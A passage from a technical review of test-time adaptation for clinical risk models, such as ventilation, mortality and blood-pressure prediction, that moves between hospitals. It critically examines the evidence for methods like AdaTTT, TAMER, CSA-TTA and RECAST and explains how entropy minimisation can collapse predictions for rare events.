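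So the gain of 0.010 at Site A might come from the updates, the extra training tasks, or both. Sun and colleagues found that nearly half of their improvement on newly collected photographs came from joint training. The same uncertainty applies to the methods that did worse. Ordinary test-time training, for example, might have lost accuracy because its updates did harm or because training with uniform masking gave it a worse starting network.

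One result does suggest that the updates help. As Lu and Nemati increased the number of gradient steps from one to five, AdaTTT's AUROC rose in all three groups. The variants without transport or without dynamic masking fluctuated more, especially at Site B. If the gain had come entirely from training, more steps should have made no difference. But the curves start at one step. A point at zero steps would have been easy to compute and would have shown directly how much of the gain came from the updates.

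### The Boston sample

AdaTTT helped most on MIMIC-IV, where the test patients are also the hardest to account for. The full database has 35,534 eligible stays, 15.4% of which ended in ventilation. Lu and Nemati say they randomly reduced this to 2,069 stays to save computing time.

The time saved is substantial. At about 1.5 seconds per prediction and one prediction for each hour of a stay, processing all the stays one after another would take more than two months if each unventilated patient stayed 141 hours, the median Lam and colleagues report. Lu and Nemati also repeated each experiment 20 times.

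But random sampling doesn't explain the low event rate. A random draw of 2,069 stays should include about 318 ventilated patients, with a standard deviation of 16. The sample has 244 (11.8%). A shortfall that large would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 draws, so something else must have removed ventilated patients.

Lu and Nemati may have excluded more patients, though they don't mention doing so. Lam and colleagues think the event rate in MIMIC-IV is high because the database lacks ventilator readings from outside the emergency department and intensive care. The rule meant to exclude patients who were already on a ventilator could therefore miss those ventilated on another ward, and the record would show them going on a ventilator soon after they arrived. Ventilated patients in MIMIC-IV did have their first ventilator reading after a median of 10 hours in intensive care, compared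 with 28 hours in San Diego. Removing some of the patients who were already on a ventilator would lower the event rate and arguably make the sample better than the full database.

Patients already on a ventilator affect more than the event rate. For them, the model would be "predicting" something that has already happened, from measurements that the machine influences, such as breathing rate, which partly reflects the machine's settings. Some of the unadapted model's loss on MIMIC-IV may therefore come from mislabelled patients rather than from any difference between Boston and San Diego. Nobody can tell how many such patients remain in the sample of 2,069, or whether AdaTTT's gain of 0.019 came from ranking them differently. Running AdaTTT on another random sample, with a stated rule for handling these patients, would show whether the gain holds up.

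## What have the other experiments on patient records shown?

Most other researchers who let models update themselves on hospital data report gains. But in most of these experiments, the training and test patients came from the same hospital, so the gains are weak evidence that updates help when a model moves to a new hospital. The clearest gains came from methods that could learn from recorded values of the quantity they predict, such as blood pressure. Hospitals don't have such values for events like death or ventilation.

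### TAMER's adaptation layer

*TAMER* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on for an existing clinical network, called the backbone. The backbone turns a patient's record into a list of features, and a small network called the adaptation layer is trained to reproduce them. Its output goes to a mixture of experts, a set of small networks that can specialise in different kinds of patient. A router sets each expert's weight for a given patient, and the weighted result determines the predicted risk.

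All the parts learn together during training, from known outcomes and from the reconstruction error. In use, the backbone and the experts stay fixed, and each new batch of patients updates the adaptation layer through a gradient step that reduces the reconstruction error. The software then predicts outcomes for that batch using the updated layer, which it never resets.

Unlike Lu and Nemati's masking task, this task hides none of the input. A layer that passed the features through unchanged would solve it perfectly, so the updates push the layer toward passing on whatever the backbone produces. They don't pull unusual features back toward those the experts were trained on, as the penalties in TTT++ do, and it is unclear why they should correct for a shift.

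Zhu and colleagues tested TAMER with nine backbones on four collections of intensive care records: MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV, eICU (a database from many US hospitals) and 4,000 stays from a 2012 prediction contest. The models predicted death in hospital and, on the two MIMIC databases, readmission within 30 days. TAMER raised the AUPRC in 53 of the 54 comparisons, although the AUROC fell in 11.

Zhu and colleagues split each dataset at random, with 70% of stays for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The training and test patients came from the same hospitals and years and differed only by chance, so the updates had no systematic difference to correct. A model can do better on such a split because of its architecture, its training or luck. The consistent gains suggest that TAMER is a useful addition to many networks, but they can't show that it would make up for a move to another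 hospital.

### Separating the parts

Zhu and colleagues also tested the parts of TAMER separately with one backbone, a GRU (a standard network that reads a record step by step). The table gives the AUPRC for predicting death, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Version | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| GRU alone | 52.96 | 50.68 |
| With the adaptation layer | 54.50 | 55.58 |
| With the experts | 53.62 | 55.93 |
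| With both | 54.63 | 56.33 |
| With both, adaptation layer after the experts | 52.80 | 53.19 |
| With both, updates off | 53.32 | 52.67 |

On MIMIC-IV, the full add-on gained 5.65 points over the GRU. The experts alone gained 5.25, so the adaptation layer added only 0.40. The standard deviation from resampling the test patients is about 1.9, nearly five times the adaptation layer's gain.

In the last row, the updates seem to matter much more. Switching them off lowered the AUPRC by 3.66, about two thirds of the total gain. But Zhu and colleagues describe this version as equivalent to a GRU with experts only, which scores 55.93 elsewhere in the paper. They don't explain why the two scores differ by more than three points. If their description is right, this version isn't a no-update control either, because that network never had an adaptation layer.

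Differences of three or four points may just be noise from training. The AUPRC on MIMIC-IV was 53.85 with four experts, 51.88 with eight, 56.33 with 16 and 54.02 with 32, and there is no obvious reason why eight experts should do worse than four. Zhu and colleagues used a single random seed, so we can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better design or a lucky run. Their main result, 56.33, is also the best in their tests of the number of experts and of the size of the update steps. They mention using validation data to choose the model's learning rate and size, but not these two settings. If they chose them on the test patients, the main result is too high.

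The updates were probably too small to matter much. The MIMIC-IV test set has about 11,400 stays, or 12 batches of up to 1,024. The best step size was 0.00001. If the software makes one update per batch with AdamW, the optimiser used in training, each update changes a weight by roughly the step size, so all 12 change it by about 0.0001. Steps ten times larger lowered the AUPRC to 53.57.

Zhu and colleagues also report that TAMER beats test-time training, which scored 55.58. Their own adaptation layer without the experts got the same score, so they seem to have compared TAMER with one of its parts.

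### Two databases from one hospital

Zhu and colleagues evaluated TAMER under distribution shift by training models on one MIMIC database and testing them on the other. AUPRC rose in 17 of 18 comparisons. The table shows four of the nine backbones.

| Backbone | MIMIC-III to IV, unadapted | With TAMER | MIMIC-IV to III, unadapted | With TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 48.37 | 51.84 | 31.17 | 31.47 |
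| GRASP | 53.16 | 54.23 | 31.57 | 38.08 |
| AICare | 48.35 | 49.58 | 29.88 | 37.00 |
| ConCare | 51.77 | 52.50 | 31.85 | 30.53 |

The exception was ConCare in the transfer from MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-III, where adding TAMER lowered its AUPRC from 31.85 to 30.53 and its AUROC from 77.57 to 76.37. Without TAMER, ConCare was the best of the nine backbones in that direction on both measures. Each backbone was compared with the whole of TAMER, so the gains in the other 17 cases could come from the experts rather than the test-time updates.

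Zhu and colleagues conclude that TAMER can handle differences between hospital systems, but both databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV starts in 2008, so they share several years and some patients. *DISCERN* (2026), which tests mortality models on MIMIC-IV and eICU, counts its MIMIC patients as coming from one physical hospital. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses both MIMIC databases and excludes from MIMIC-III every patient who is also in MIMIC-IV.

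Zhu and colleagues don't mention such a step. Their standard deviations in the cross-database tests are less than half those in the same-database tests, which suggests that they tested on the whole of the other database. If so, some models may have seen test patients and their outcomes during training.

There is still a real shift between the two databases. On MIMIC-IV, the GRU scored 50.68 when trained on that database and 48.37 when trained on MIMIC-III. On MIMIC-III, its score dropped from 52.96 to 31.17 when it was trained on MIMIC-IV instead. One possible reason is that the Boston hospital replaced its bedside charting software, CareVue, in 2008. MIMIC-III contains records from both the old and the new software, while MIMIC-IV contains only the new kind. A model trained on MIMIC-IV would therefore meet unfamiliar records in MIMIC-III, while one trained on MIMIC-III would have seen both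 kinds. If different codes or charting intervals cause much of the loss, the problem lies partly in the data pipeline.

### Borrowing episodes of low blood pressure

During an operation, a patient's blood pressure can drop far enough to injure the kidneys or heart, and a few minutes' warning lets the anaesthetist act. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2025) adapt a forecasting model to each patient during surgery in *Cross-Sample Augmented Test-Time Adaptation for Personalized Intraoperative Hypotension Prediction*. The model uses the last 15 minutes of vital signs to forecast blood pressure for the next 5, 10 or 15 minutes. They define low pressure as a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury for at least a minute.

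The method, CSA-TTA, learns partly by filling in hidden values, as in ordinary test-time training. It also practises on earlier parts of the operation. At 10:30, for example, the software can give the model the readings from 10:00 to 10:15 and compare its forecast with what happened from 10:15 to 10:30. The model therefore learns the true outcomes within minutes, which a model that predicts ventilation can't do.

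A patient's own history is a poor source of examples because low blood pressure is rare. It makes up 12.6% of the samples in the main dataset, and less than 10% for two thirds of patients. A model that adapts to an hour of steady pressure tends to forecast more steady pressure and miss a sudden drop.

Li, Zhan and colleagues therefore borrow examples from other patients. They cut earlier patients' recordings into segments, separate those with low pressure from those without, and use an algorithm to group each set by the shape of the curves. For a new patient, the software finds the group closest to her recent readings and picks the three most similar segments in it, using a measure that allows one curve to run faster or slower than the other. It alters these segments slightly, for example by adding noise, and trains the model on them together with her own readings. It mixes segments with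 and without low pressure in a fixed ratio, such as three to four. Training changes only 1% to 5% of the model's weights.

The main dataset, VitalDB, has 2,150 usable operations from Seoul National University Hospital, with 10% set aside for testing. Li, Zhan and colleagues adapted two general-purpose forecasting models, TimesFM and UniTS. The table shows results after further training on VitalDB, with readings every 30 seconds. F1 combines recall (the share of low-pressure cases the model finds) and precision (the share of its warnings that are right). The error is the mean squared error of the forecast pressure.

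| Method | TimesFM, F1 | TimesFM, error | UniTS, F1 | UniTS, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 65.80 | 76.27 | 63.83 | 81.77 |
| Test-time training | 65.77 | 76.28 | 63.47 | 81.20 |
| TTT++ | 65.80 | 76.19 | 63.17 | 81.20 |
| CSA-TTA | 66.07 | 72.93 | 65.57 | 79.31 |

Test-time training and TTT++ did about as well as no adaptation, or slightly worse. CSA-TTA had the best F1 and the lowest error, but its gains were small. For example, it lowered TimesFM's average absolute error from 5.94 to 5.82 millimetres of mercury.

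CSA-TTA did not perform best on every measure. With TimesFM, it detected slightly fewer of the low-pressure cases than the unadapted model (62.33% against 62.67%). With UniTS, 72.88% of its warnings were correct, against 76.09% for test-time training, which detected fewer cases. When UniTS had no further training on VitalDB, CSA-TTA raised F1 by 5.07 points but lowered precision by 4.58 points.

The borrowed and altered segments explain part of the improvement. When TimesFM adapted only to the patient's own history, it reached an F1 of 65.90 and an error of 74.79. Adding those segments raised F1 by 0.17 and lowered the error by 1.86. Adapting to random segments from other patients, without the patient's own history, gave an F1 of 65.73, no better than the model without adaptation.

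Most of the benefit depended on knowing the true later readings. Filling in hidden values, the part of the method that would still work without outcomes, barely helped alone. Averaged over the three forecast lengths, it lowered the error of TimesFM from 76.27 to 75.99. Training only on known later readings lowered it to 74.62, and doing both lowered it to 72.93.

Li, Zhan and colleagues also report very narrow confidence intervals for UniTS, which they say come from five random splits of the data. But the unadapted model's recall has a standard deviation of exactly zero across the five splits, which would be very unlikely if the test patients had changed. The intervals seem to reflect only the randomness in the updates, not the choice of patients.

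They also tested the method on 130 operations from another hospital, without training the models further. UniTS's F1 rose from 56.10 to 63.80, and TimesFM's from 70.23 to 71.60. Neither model had first trained on surgical patients in Seoul, so this doesn't test moving a model between hospitals. The borrowed segments came from 910 earlier operations in the second dataset, so the method also needed local recordings in which the later blood pressure was known.

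### Occasional cuff readings

*RECAST* (Jo, Song and Kwon, 2026) estimates blood pressure between occasional cuff readings from continuous body signals, such as the electrocardiogram. As a patient's signals arrive, the software stores recent segments in two queues, one for those with a blood pressure reading and one for those without. Up to a quarter of each training batch comes from the queue with readings.

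Test-time calibration, an earlier method from the same group, fills the batch with the most recent segments. RECAST instead scores each stored segment by its similarity to the current one and lowers the score with age, so an old segment counts only if it closely matches the patient's present state. It also drops segments on which the model's predictions are too uncertain. RECAST then updates the encoder for five steps and leaves the prediction head fixed.

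The table gives the average error for systolic pressure (the upper number) in millimetres of mercury. PulseDB comes from surgical and intensive care recordings, and MC-MED from an emergency department.

| Method | PulseDB | MC-MED |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 14.85 | 17.53 |
| Updates without blood pressure readings | 16.01 | 19.16 |
| Test-time calibration | 6.52 | 11.63 |
| RECAST | 6.20 | 11.22 |

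Updates that used only the signals, by reconstructing hidden parts of them, made the estimates worse on both datasets. The resulting estimates were about as accurate as predicting the average pressure for every patient, which would give an error of roughly 16 on PulseDB and 19 on MC-MED if pressures follow a normal distribution. Updates that also used readings cut the error by a third to a half or more. Choosing the segments more carefully cut it by a further 0.3 to 0.4.

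Jo and colleagues don't compare RECAST with repeating the patient's last reading. That method could do well in the emergency department, where the median patient's systolic pressure varied with a standard deviation of only 7.6. If successive readings were independent, they would differ by about 8.6 on average, less than RECAST's error of 11.22. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because 852 of the 2,244 patients had only one cuff reading and so had no earlier reading to repeat. The PulseDB test is also easier than normal care because the model received a reference reading every 100 seconds, far more often than a nurse would normally take one.

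### Adapting to a patient and adapting to a hospital

CSA-TTA and RECAST adapt to one patient, which is a different problem from adapting to a new hospital. If a model estimates a woman's systolic pressure as 120 when the cuff reads 135, the software can add 15 to her later estimates. This will probably help her, because the cause may be her stiff arteries or the position of a sensor, but the correction is of no use for the next patient.

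Suppose the new hospital's equipment also makes every estimate 4 too low, and the corrections that individual patients need vary around 4 with a standard deviation of 12. We can't tell from one woman's cuff readings how much of her correction of 15 comes from the hospital, but this doesn't matter for her own estimates. For a new patient with no readings, the software could correct only the hospital's share. Averaging the corrections of 100 earlier patients would estimate that share with a standard error of 1.2.

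Blood pressure suits patient-level adaptation because staff measure it repeatedly, so a model can learn from a patient's earlier readings. For death or ventilation, the model has no such earlier outcomes. Lu and Nemati's ventilator method resets after every prediction, so it can't learn differences in event rates, testing habits and treatment rules, which show up only across many patients.

Even within one patient, updating the weights may not be the best way to use new data. Li, Qi and colleagues developed ICare-DT, a model of intensive care patients, on the eICU database, which covers 208 hospitals. An earlier version kept adapting its forecasting heads to each patient during the stay. They compared that version with the same model using fixed weights on 1,895 test patients, for five events such as kidney injury and low blood pressure, each at four time horizons. They counted an improvement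 only if both the AUROC and the log loss improved after correction for multiple tests.

None of the 20 combinations met that standard, whether the heads adapted separately or together. One combination in each set-up was significantly worse, with AUROC falling by 0.017 for low blood oxygen within 6 hours and by 0.050 for low blood pressure within 48 hours. Li, Qi and colleagues then stopped updating the weights.

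Their final model reads the whole record again every hour with the same weights. They tested how well it predicted whether vital signs such as heart rate would cross the training patients' average. Forecasts made 12 to 30 hours into the stay had AUROCs 0.073 to 0.153 higher than its hour-6 forecasts for the same period. Part of that gain comes from forecasting closer to the event. Still, a model doesn't have to change its weights to benefit from a patient's latest measurements, and Vent.io also works this way. An adapted model should therefore be compared with a fixed one that reads equally recent data.

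### Experiments that changed the hospital

Li, Qi and colleagues also took the final model from eICU and tested it, with its weights fixed, on 14,211 stays at a new hospital, recorded in MIMIC-IV. Reading the later hours still improved its forecasts in eight of the nine combinations they could test, raising AUROC by 0.025 to 0.114. But the model beat ranking patients by their last measured value in only one of the nine and did worse in two, whereas on eICU it had beaten that ranking in 11 of 12.

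The two databases also differ in what they record. Arterial oxygen saturation has a value in 49.2% of hours in eICU but only 1.2% in MIMIC-IV, so Li, Qi and colleagues dropped that forecast. The gap is partly due to the data pipeline, which combines monitor readings with blood tests for eICU. Most laboratory values appear 1.4 to 4.4 times as often in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. Adaptation would have to handle differences like these, but the experiment didn't include any updates in Boston.

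*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) trains on eICU hospitals in the Northeast and South and tests on those in the West and Midwest. It reports relative gains in F1 of 12% for predicting diagnoses and 9% for predicting heart failure. The method is domain adaptation, which adjusts a model during training and not as patients arrive. The result is therefore evidence that differences between hospitals can be partly corrected, but not that test-time updates can correct them.

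*SLICES* (2026) tests transfer in both directions between MIMIC-IV and eICU. Models first train on one database without outcomes, through tasks such as filling in hidden values, and then train further on outcomes from the other. For predicting death, these models came within 0.004 to 0.010 in AUPRC of models that did both stages on the target database. The choice of database for the first stage made little difference once the models could learn from local outcomes.

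## When can adaptation without outcomes not help, or do harm?

A method that adapts a model without outcomes learns only from the new patients' measurements. If the new hospital differs in a way that those measurements don't show, the method can't correct for the difference, however many patients it processes.

### Two hospitals with identical measurements

Suppose two hospitals admit the same kinds of patients and record the same measurements. At both, some patients arrive breathing fast with low oxygen, like the woman with pneumonia. Doctors at the early-ventilating hospital put 30% of these patients on a ventilator within 24 hours. Doctors at the oxygen-first hospital try high-flow nasal oxygen first and put only 15% on a ventilator in that time.

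An adaptation method $A$ takes what the source hospital supplies, $M$ (the trained model and perhaps some statistics), and the new hospital's records, and returns a prediction rule:

$$\hat f = A(M, X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

If $P(X)$ is the same at both hospitals, the method returns the same rule at both, apart from chance differences between samples, because it receives the same kind of input. Let $r$ be the risk that this rule gives the fast-breathing group. The group's Brier score is $(r-0.30)^2+0.21$ at the early-ventilating hospital and $(r-0.15)^2+0.1275$ at the other. The constants 0.21 and 0.1275 would remain even with a perfect model, and the squared terms are the increase from predicting the wrong risk. The best compromise is $r=22.5\%$, which adds 0.0056 to the score at each hospital. Any other value adds more at one of them, and data from more patients wouldn't change this.

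The method can't get the ranking right either. Suppose another group of patients has a 20% risk at both hospitals. The fast breathers should rank above this group at the early-ventilating hospital and below it at the oxygen-first hospital, so no single rule can rank the two groups correctly at both.

The two hospitals' records start to differ once nurses chart the high-flow oxygen. Software could detect that difference, but the records alone wouldn't show how many of those patients end up on a ventilator.

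Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing $P_S(X,Y)$ and $P_T(X)$ exactly is not enough to work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy at the target hospital. This also requires an assumption about the shift that, combined with these distributions, leaves only one possible $P_T(Y\mid X)$. Without such an assumption, a hospital can't tell from unlabelled records whether an adapted model is more accurate than the original.

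They also show that covariate shift and label shift can produce the same unlabelled data. In the earlier ventilator example, the rise in the share of patients with alerts from 12.6% to 15.9% fits both explanations equally well, but the event rate would be 11.8% under label shift and 5.9% under covariate shift.

### Assumptions that get around the limit

Under covariate shift, the source hospital's risks remain correct for every kind of patient it treated. Under label shift, the odds correction gives the right risks. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) notes that nobody can verify such assumptions in practice, because checking them requires outcomes from the target hospital.

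Assuming covariate shift also doesn't help with patients unlike any at the source hospital. If a model has been fitted only to adults, two target hospitals could both be consistent with all of its training data and still have completely different risks for children. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition and describes one response, a learner that may reject the new data instead of returning a predictor. Test-time training has no such option, and although it may reduce the auxiliary error on a child's record, that doesn't show that the predicted risk is right.

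Weaker assumptions can also be enough. *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) lets the measurements of patients with a given outcome change between hospitals if a single hidden variable accounts for the change. Under further conditions, one source hospital and unlabelled target data then determine the target's risks. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) uses recorded stand-ins for a hidden variable, and one version learns from several source hospitals with known outcomes. In the ventilator example, the hidden variable might be how readily doctors intubate, and the stand-in might be how they use oxygen masks. The method would need source hospitals with different habits and a stand-in that relates to those habits in the same way at every hospital.

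Adaptation without outcomes does not help when the outcome is defined differently in use than in training. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a flu prognosis model whose "complications" class covers more conditions in use than it did in training, and concludes that adaptation is impossible in this case without labelled target data. The disagreement over how to define sepsis for Epic's model was a problem of this kind.

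Adaptation without outcomes is not guaranteed to work, but it can when a shift happens to be favourable. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy from the share of predictions above a confidence threshold, and their estimates were two to four times as accurate as earlier ones on image and text benchmarks. Many of those shifts changed how a picture looked but not its correct label, whereas a different treatment rule changes the correct prediction.

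### Entropy and rare events

TENT and SAR make a model's predictions more confident by lowering their entropy. An ideal photo classifier would be nearly certain of most labels, but an ideal risk model is often uncertain. If 20% of patients with a given record go on a ventilator, the right prediction for those patients is 20%, and lowering its entropy makes it wrong.

Let $z$ be the log-odds of the predicted risk $p$. Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation*, give the slope of the entropy:

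$$\frac{dH}{dz}=p(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The slope of the entropy with respect to the log-odds is positive when the predicted risk is below 50%, so a step that lowers entropy also lowers the predicted risk. For a predicted risk of 20%, the slope is $0.2\times0.8\times\ln 4=0.222$. One step of size 1 takes the log-odds from −1.386 to −1.608, and the risk falls to 16.7%.

| Original risk | 5% | 20% | 45% | 60% |
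|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one step | 4.4% | 16.7% | 43.8% | 62.3% |
| After ten steps | 1.8% | 3.9% | 18.3% | 90.0% |

With an event rate near 5% in training, entropy minimisation lowers almost every patient's predicted risk, even if events are more common at the new hospital. At a hospital with a rate of 11.8%, correcting the odds for the new rate would raise a predicted risk of 20% to 38%, but entropy minimisation would still lower it.

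The table assumes that each patient's log-odds move independently. In practice all patients share the model's weights, so the low-risk majority also affects the few patients above 50%. Suppose 95 patients have a predicted risk of 38% and five have a predicted risk of 62%, and an update can only add the same number to everybody's log-odds. The 95 outweigh the five, so each update lowers everyone's log-odds, and after four steps of size 1 the five patients' predicted risk is 49%. From then on, minimizing their own entropy also lowers their predicted risk.

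Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues prove that this process can take every predicted risk to zero. This happens with any gradient descent step size if more cases start below 50% than above it, all equally far from 50% in log-odds and none more certain than about 68%. Because the shift is the same for every patient, their order and the AUROC wouldn't change, but before long no patient would reach the alert threshold.

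They tested the idea on image segmentation, where software marks the pixels that belong to an object. They used the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match. On photographs of skin lesions, which often fill only a small part of the picture, TENT lowered the score from 0.486 to 0.427. Another entropy method lowered it to 0.006, so it missed almost every lesion. On everyday photographs with less imbalance, TENT raised the score from 0.532 to 0.542.

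Their remedy picks the most confident 20% of pixels in each predicted class, gives the two classes equal weight, and trains the model on those predicted labels. It reached 0.587 on the skin lesions, compared with 0.003 without equal weights. A ventilator model would often have only one class to train on, because if no patient in the unit has a predicted risk above 50%, every training example is labelled "no ventilator".

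Kim and colleagues found signs of such one-sided predictions in patient records. Besides TENT and SAR, they tried LAME, which adjusts the outputs so that similar patients get similar predictions. Its balanced accuracy for death in intensive care was 50.0%, the score for predicting that everybody survives. For lead in children's blood, the unadapted network already scored 50.0%, and none of the six existing methods they tried changed that. They attribute these results to the structure of the data. Entropy minimisation works best if cases with the same label form a cluster, but two patients with similar records can have different outcomes because of unrecorded factors. Their plot of the missing clusters uses a credit dataset, though unrecorded factors surely matter for ventilation too.

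### Why some shifts make a model collapse

Entropy minimisation improves a model under some shifts and ruins it under others. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces the failures to a bias already present before adaptation. In a trained image network, the features of each class form a cluster, and the classifier puts boundaries between the clusters. A distribution shift can move part of one cluster across a boundary, where it merges with another cluster, and the model then assigns too many images to that second class.

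TENT changes the normalisation layers but not the classifier, so the decision boundary stays fixed. Similar images get similar gradients, and entropy minimisation pulls similarly classified images closer together. Misclassified images therefore move further into the wrong class, and images near the boundary move the same way. Each update starts from a more biased model than the last, until the model puts every image in one class.

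Nielen and colleagues trained a network on tissue images from one hospital to detect breast cancer that had spread, then adapted it with TENT at other hospitals. About half of the images at each hospital were normal.

| Hospitals | Truly normal | Predicted normal before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| From 2 to 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

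The network recovered from the mild bias at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 it ended up classifying every image as normal. Photographs with artificial fog gave a similar result. The model labelled 25.5% of them as geysers before adaptation and 99.3% afterwards.

Their remedy, DSBR, gives each predicted class equal influence on the update. If $l(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction for image $x$, $K$ the number of classes and $\hat P(\hat y)$ a running estimate of how often the model predicts the class it gave that image, the loss over a batch of $B$ images is

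$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{x}\frac{l(x)}{K\,\hat P(\hat y(x))}.$$

When the model calls 85% of images normal, each of those has a weight of 0.59 and each "tumour" image a weight of 3.33.

With a standard image network, DSBR raised average balanced accuracy on the tissue images from 87.4% to 96.5%. TENT averaged 87.9% and fell to about 50% on a substantial share of the hospital pairs. Across four medical datasets, DSBR's average gain was 4.2 points in balanced accuracy but 0.2 points in AUROC, and none of the methods Nielen and colleagues tried had an average AUROC gain above 1.0 point. They regard this as a limit of entropy minimisation, because it makes wrong predictions more confident along with right ones. On the tissue images, the unadapted network already had an AUROC of 97.0%, so part of the gain in balanced accuracy came from putting well-ranked images on the correct side of the decision boundary.

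The tissue images are also the only one of the four datasets with classes of equal size. On the dataset with the most unequal classes, brain scans with three types of tumour, DSBR lowered the AUROC from 70.0% to 68.1%. That network was already weak before DSBR, so the imbalance may not be the cause.

DSBR's weights are a problem when the event is rare. If a model correctly predicts the event for 5% of patients, DSBR treats this as a bias and gives each of them 19 times the weight of a patient in the majority. If the model predicts it for nobody, all patients have equal weight and DSBR is the same as TENT with a different step size. DSBR can't distinguish a hospital with few events from a model that misses them, because the predictions are the same in both cases.

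### Filtering out unreliable cases

SAR learns only from confident predictions, because its designers attributed collapse to a few cases with very large gradients. Nielen and colleagues tested that explanation by measuring each image's gradient before adaptation and then adapting separately on images with small and large gradients. The results were almost the same, and where the model collapsed, it collapsed even without the large gradients. They think filtering works instead because uncertain images lie near the boundary, where many of the misplaced ones are, and leaving them out lets the merged clusters separate again.

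In their medical experiments, SAR's balanced accuracy was identical to the unadapted network's in seven of eight combinations of dataset and network. It apparently did no harm because it barely changed the model. But SAR did worse than no adaptation when Kim and colleagues tested it on predicting death in intensive care, so filtering isn't always this safe. EATA, which filters in a similar way and also penalises changes to weights that are important for the source data, matched the unadapted network on both measures.

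Filtering by confidence also selects the wrong patients when the event is rare. At a 5% event rate, nearly all the patients who pass SAR's filter have a predicted risk below 8%, and adapting on each of them shifts the shared weights towards lower predicted risks.

### Tiny batches

Like TENT with batch normalisation, ROID fails when it adapts to one case at a time. ROID is an entropy method that gives more weight to unusual predictions. In Nielen and colleagues' standard test on corrupted photographs, it reached 46.8% accuracy with batches of 64 but only 0.1% with batches of one, compared with 31.4% for the unadapted network. DSBR reached 41.6% with batches of one, because it estimates class frequencies with a running average over past cases.

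A hospital could also use a running average, but it would include few events. If each new patient has a weight of 1%, the average reflects roughly the last 100 patients, and about five of them would go on a ventilator.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) adds a check for collapse. The software stores a bank of features, regularly reclassifies them with the current model, and resets the model if too large a share falls into one class. For a rare event, a sound model would put about 95% of a bank of recent patients into the "no ventilator" class, which looks much like collapse, so the bank would need stored examples of patients with the event.

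### Errors that build up, and harm to single patients

If a model keeps its updates, errors can accumulate, which may be one reason AdaTTT's ranking declined under sequential updating. Niu, Chen and colleagues describe remedies that include learning only from reliable cases, keeping the weights close to the source model's, and undoing updates that seem harmful.

Resetting the model after each patient stops errors from accumulating, but the update can still harm that patient's own prediction. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted a network that outlines structures on medical scans, resetting it after each case. On 230 heart scans made with a different manufacturer's equipment, adaptation hardly changed the average Dice score (+0.00006) but worsened the outline for 58.7% of the scans.

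An automatic rule then determined whether to adapt each scan. The software takes one adaptation step, measures how much of the scan changed label, and restores the original outline if the change is large. Otherwise it keeps adapting for a step or two. This rule restored the original outline for 130 of the 230 scans and cut the share that got worse to 20.0%. Most of the reduction came from adapting fewer scans, since restoring 130 at random would have left about 25.5% worse off. The average Dice score was 0.849, the same as without adaptation.

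On prostate scans, one step of adaptation raised the average score from 0.738 to 0.752, but with the rule the score was only 0.739. Setting the rule's thresholds also requires scans with known outlines, so a hospital without labels couldn't calibrate it locally.

A single patient's outcome can't show whether 31% was a better prediction than 27%, whereas an outline drawn on a scan can be checked against the correct one. Lu and Nemati's results are for whole groups of patients, so we don't know what share of patients got worse predictions from AdaTTT. Restoring the original prediction after any large change might also undo the updates for the patients who need them most.

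### Learning a hospital's recording habits

A model trained on the auxiliary task of filling in hidden measurements also learns which patients get tested. Suppose the target hospital orders urea nitrogen only when a doctor is worried. In the earlier example with a single weight $w$, the model estimates urea nitrogen as $w$ times the breathing rate, with both measured in standard deviations above average. At the source hospital, $w=1$ fits. At the target, patients with a breathing rate of 1 have a recorded urea nitrogen of 2, because only the sicker ones get the test.

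If the model keeps its updates, $w$ moves towards 2. A patient then arrives with a breathing rate of 1, and her doctor sees no reason to order the test. Her predicted risk would rise from 26.9% to as much as 50%, although the missing test suggests she is less ill than the patients who had it. Resetting the model after each patient prevents this, because the patients who had the test no longer affect her prediction.

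Filled-in values cause another problem. If staff measure albumin in only one patient in five, Vent.io's software fills in the same average for the others. A task that hides albumin will then often train the model to reproduce that average, so the model learns the software's filling rule. The simplest remedy would be to compute the auxiliary error only on values that staff measured.

Lu and Nemati warn that updates on one patient can overfit to noisy or site-specific measurements, so AdaTTT uses prototypes as an anchor. The prototypes raised AUROC by at most about 0.004. Like the feature matching in TTT++, they can also remove real differences between hospitals. If the target hospital's patients are sicker, the predicted risks would then be too low.

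Jeanselme and colleagues had their network learn testing habits on purpose, but only during training. Updating on the same tasks at a new hospital would teach the model the local habits, which could help only if a given testing pattern meant the same thing at both hospitals.

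## How do methods that use more data from the new hospital compare?

Training on outcomes from the new hospital usually improves a model more than any method that works without them. Further training on Boston patients with known outcomes raised the AUROC of Vent.io, the San Diego ventilator model, by 0.143. AdaTTT, which has the same inputs but uses no outcomes, gained 0.019 on a smaller Boston sample. But outcomes take months or years to collect, and a hospital has several other options in the meantime.

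| Method | Needs from the target hospital | Needs from the source hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training on many hospitals | Nothing | Records and outcomes from several hospitals |
| Test-time training | The current patient's record | A model with an auxiliary head |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Past records without outcomes | Records and outcomes |
| Recalibration | Tens to hundreds of events | The model |
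| Retraining | Hundreds of events or more | The model and its weights |
| Supervised domain adaptation, fusion training | Records and outcomes | Records and outcomes |
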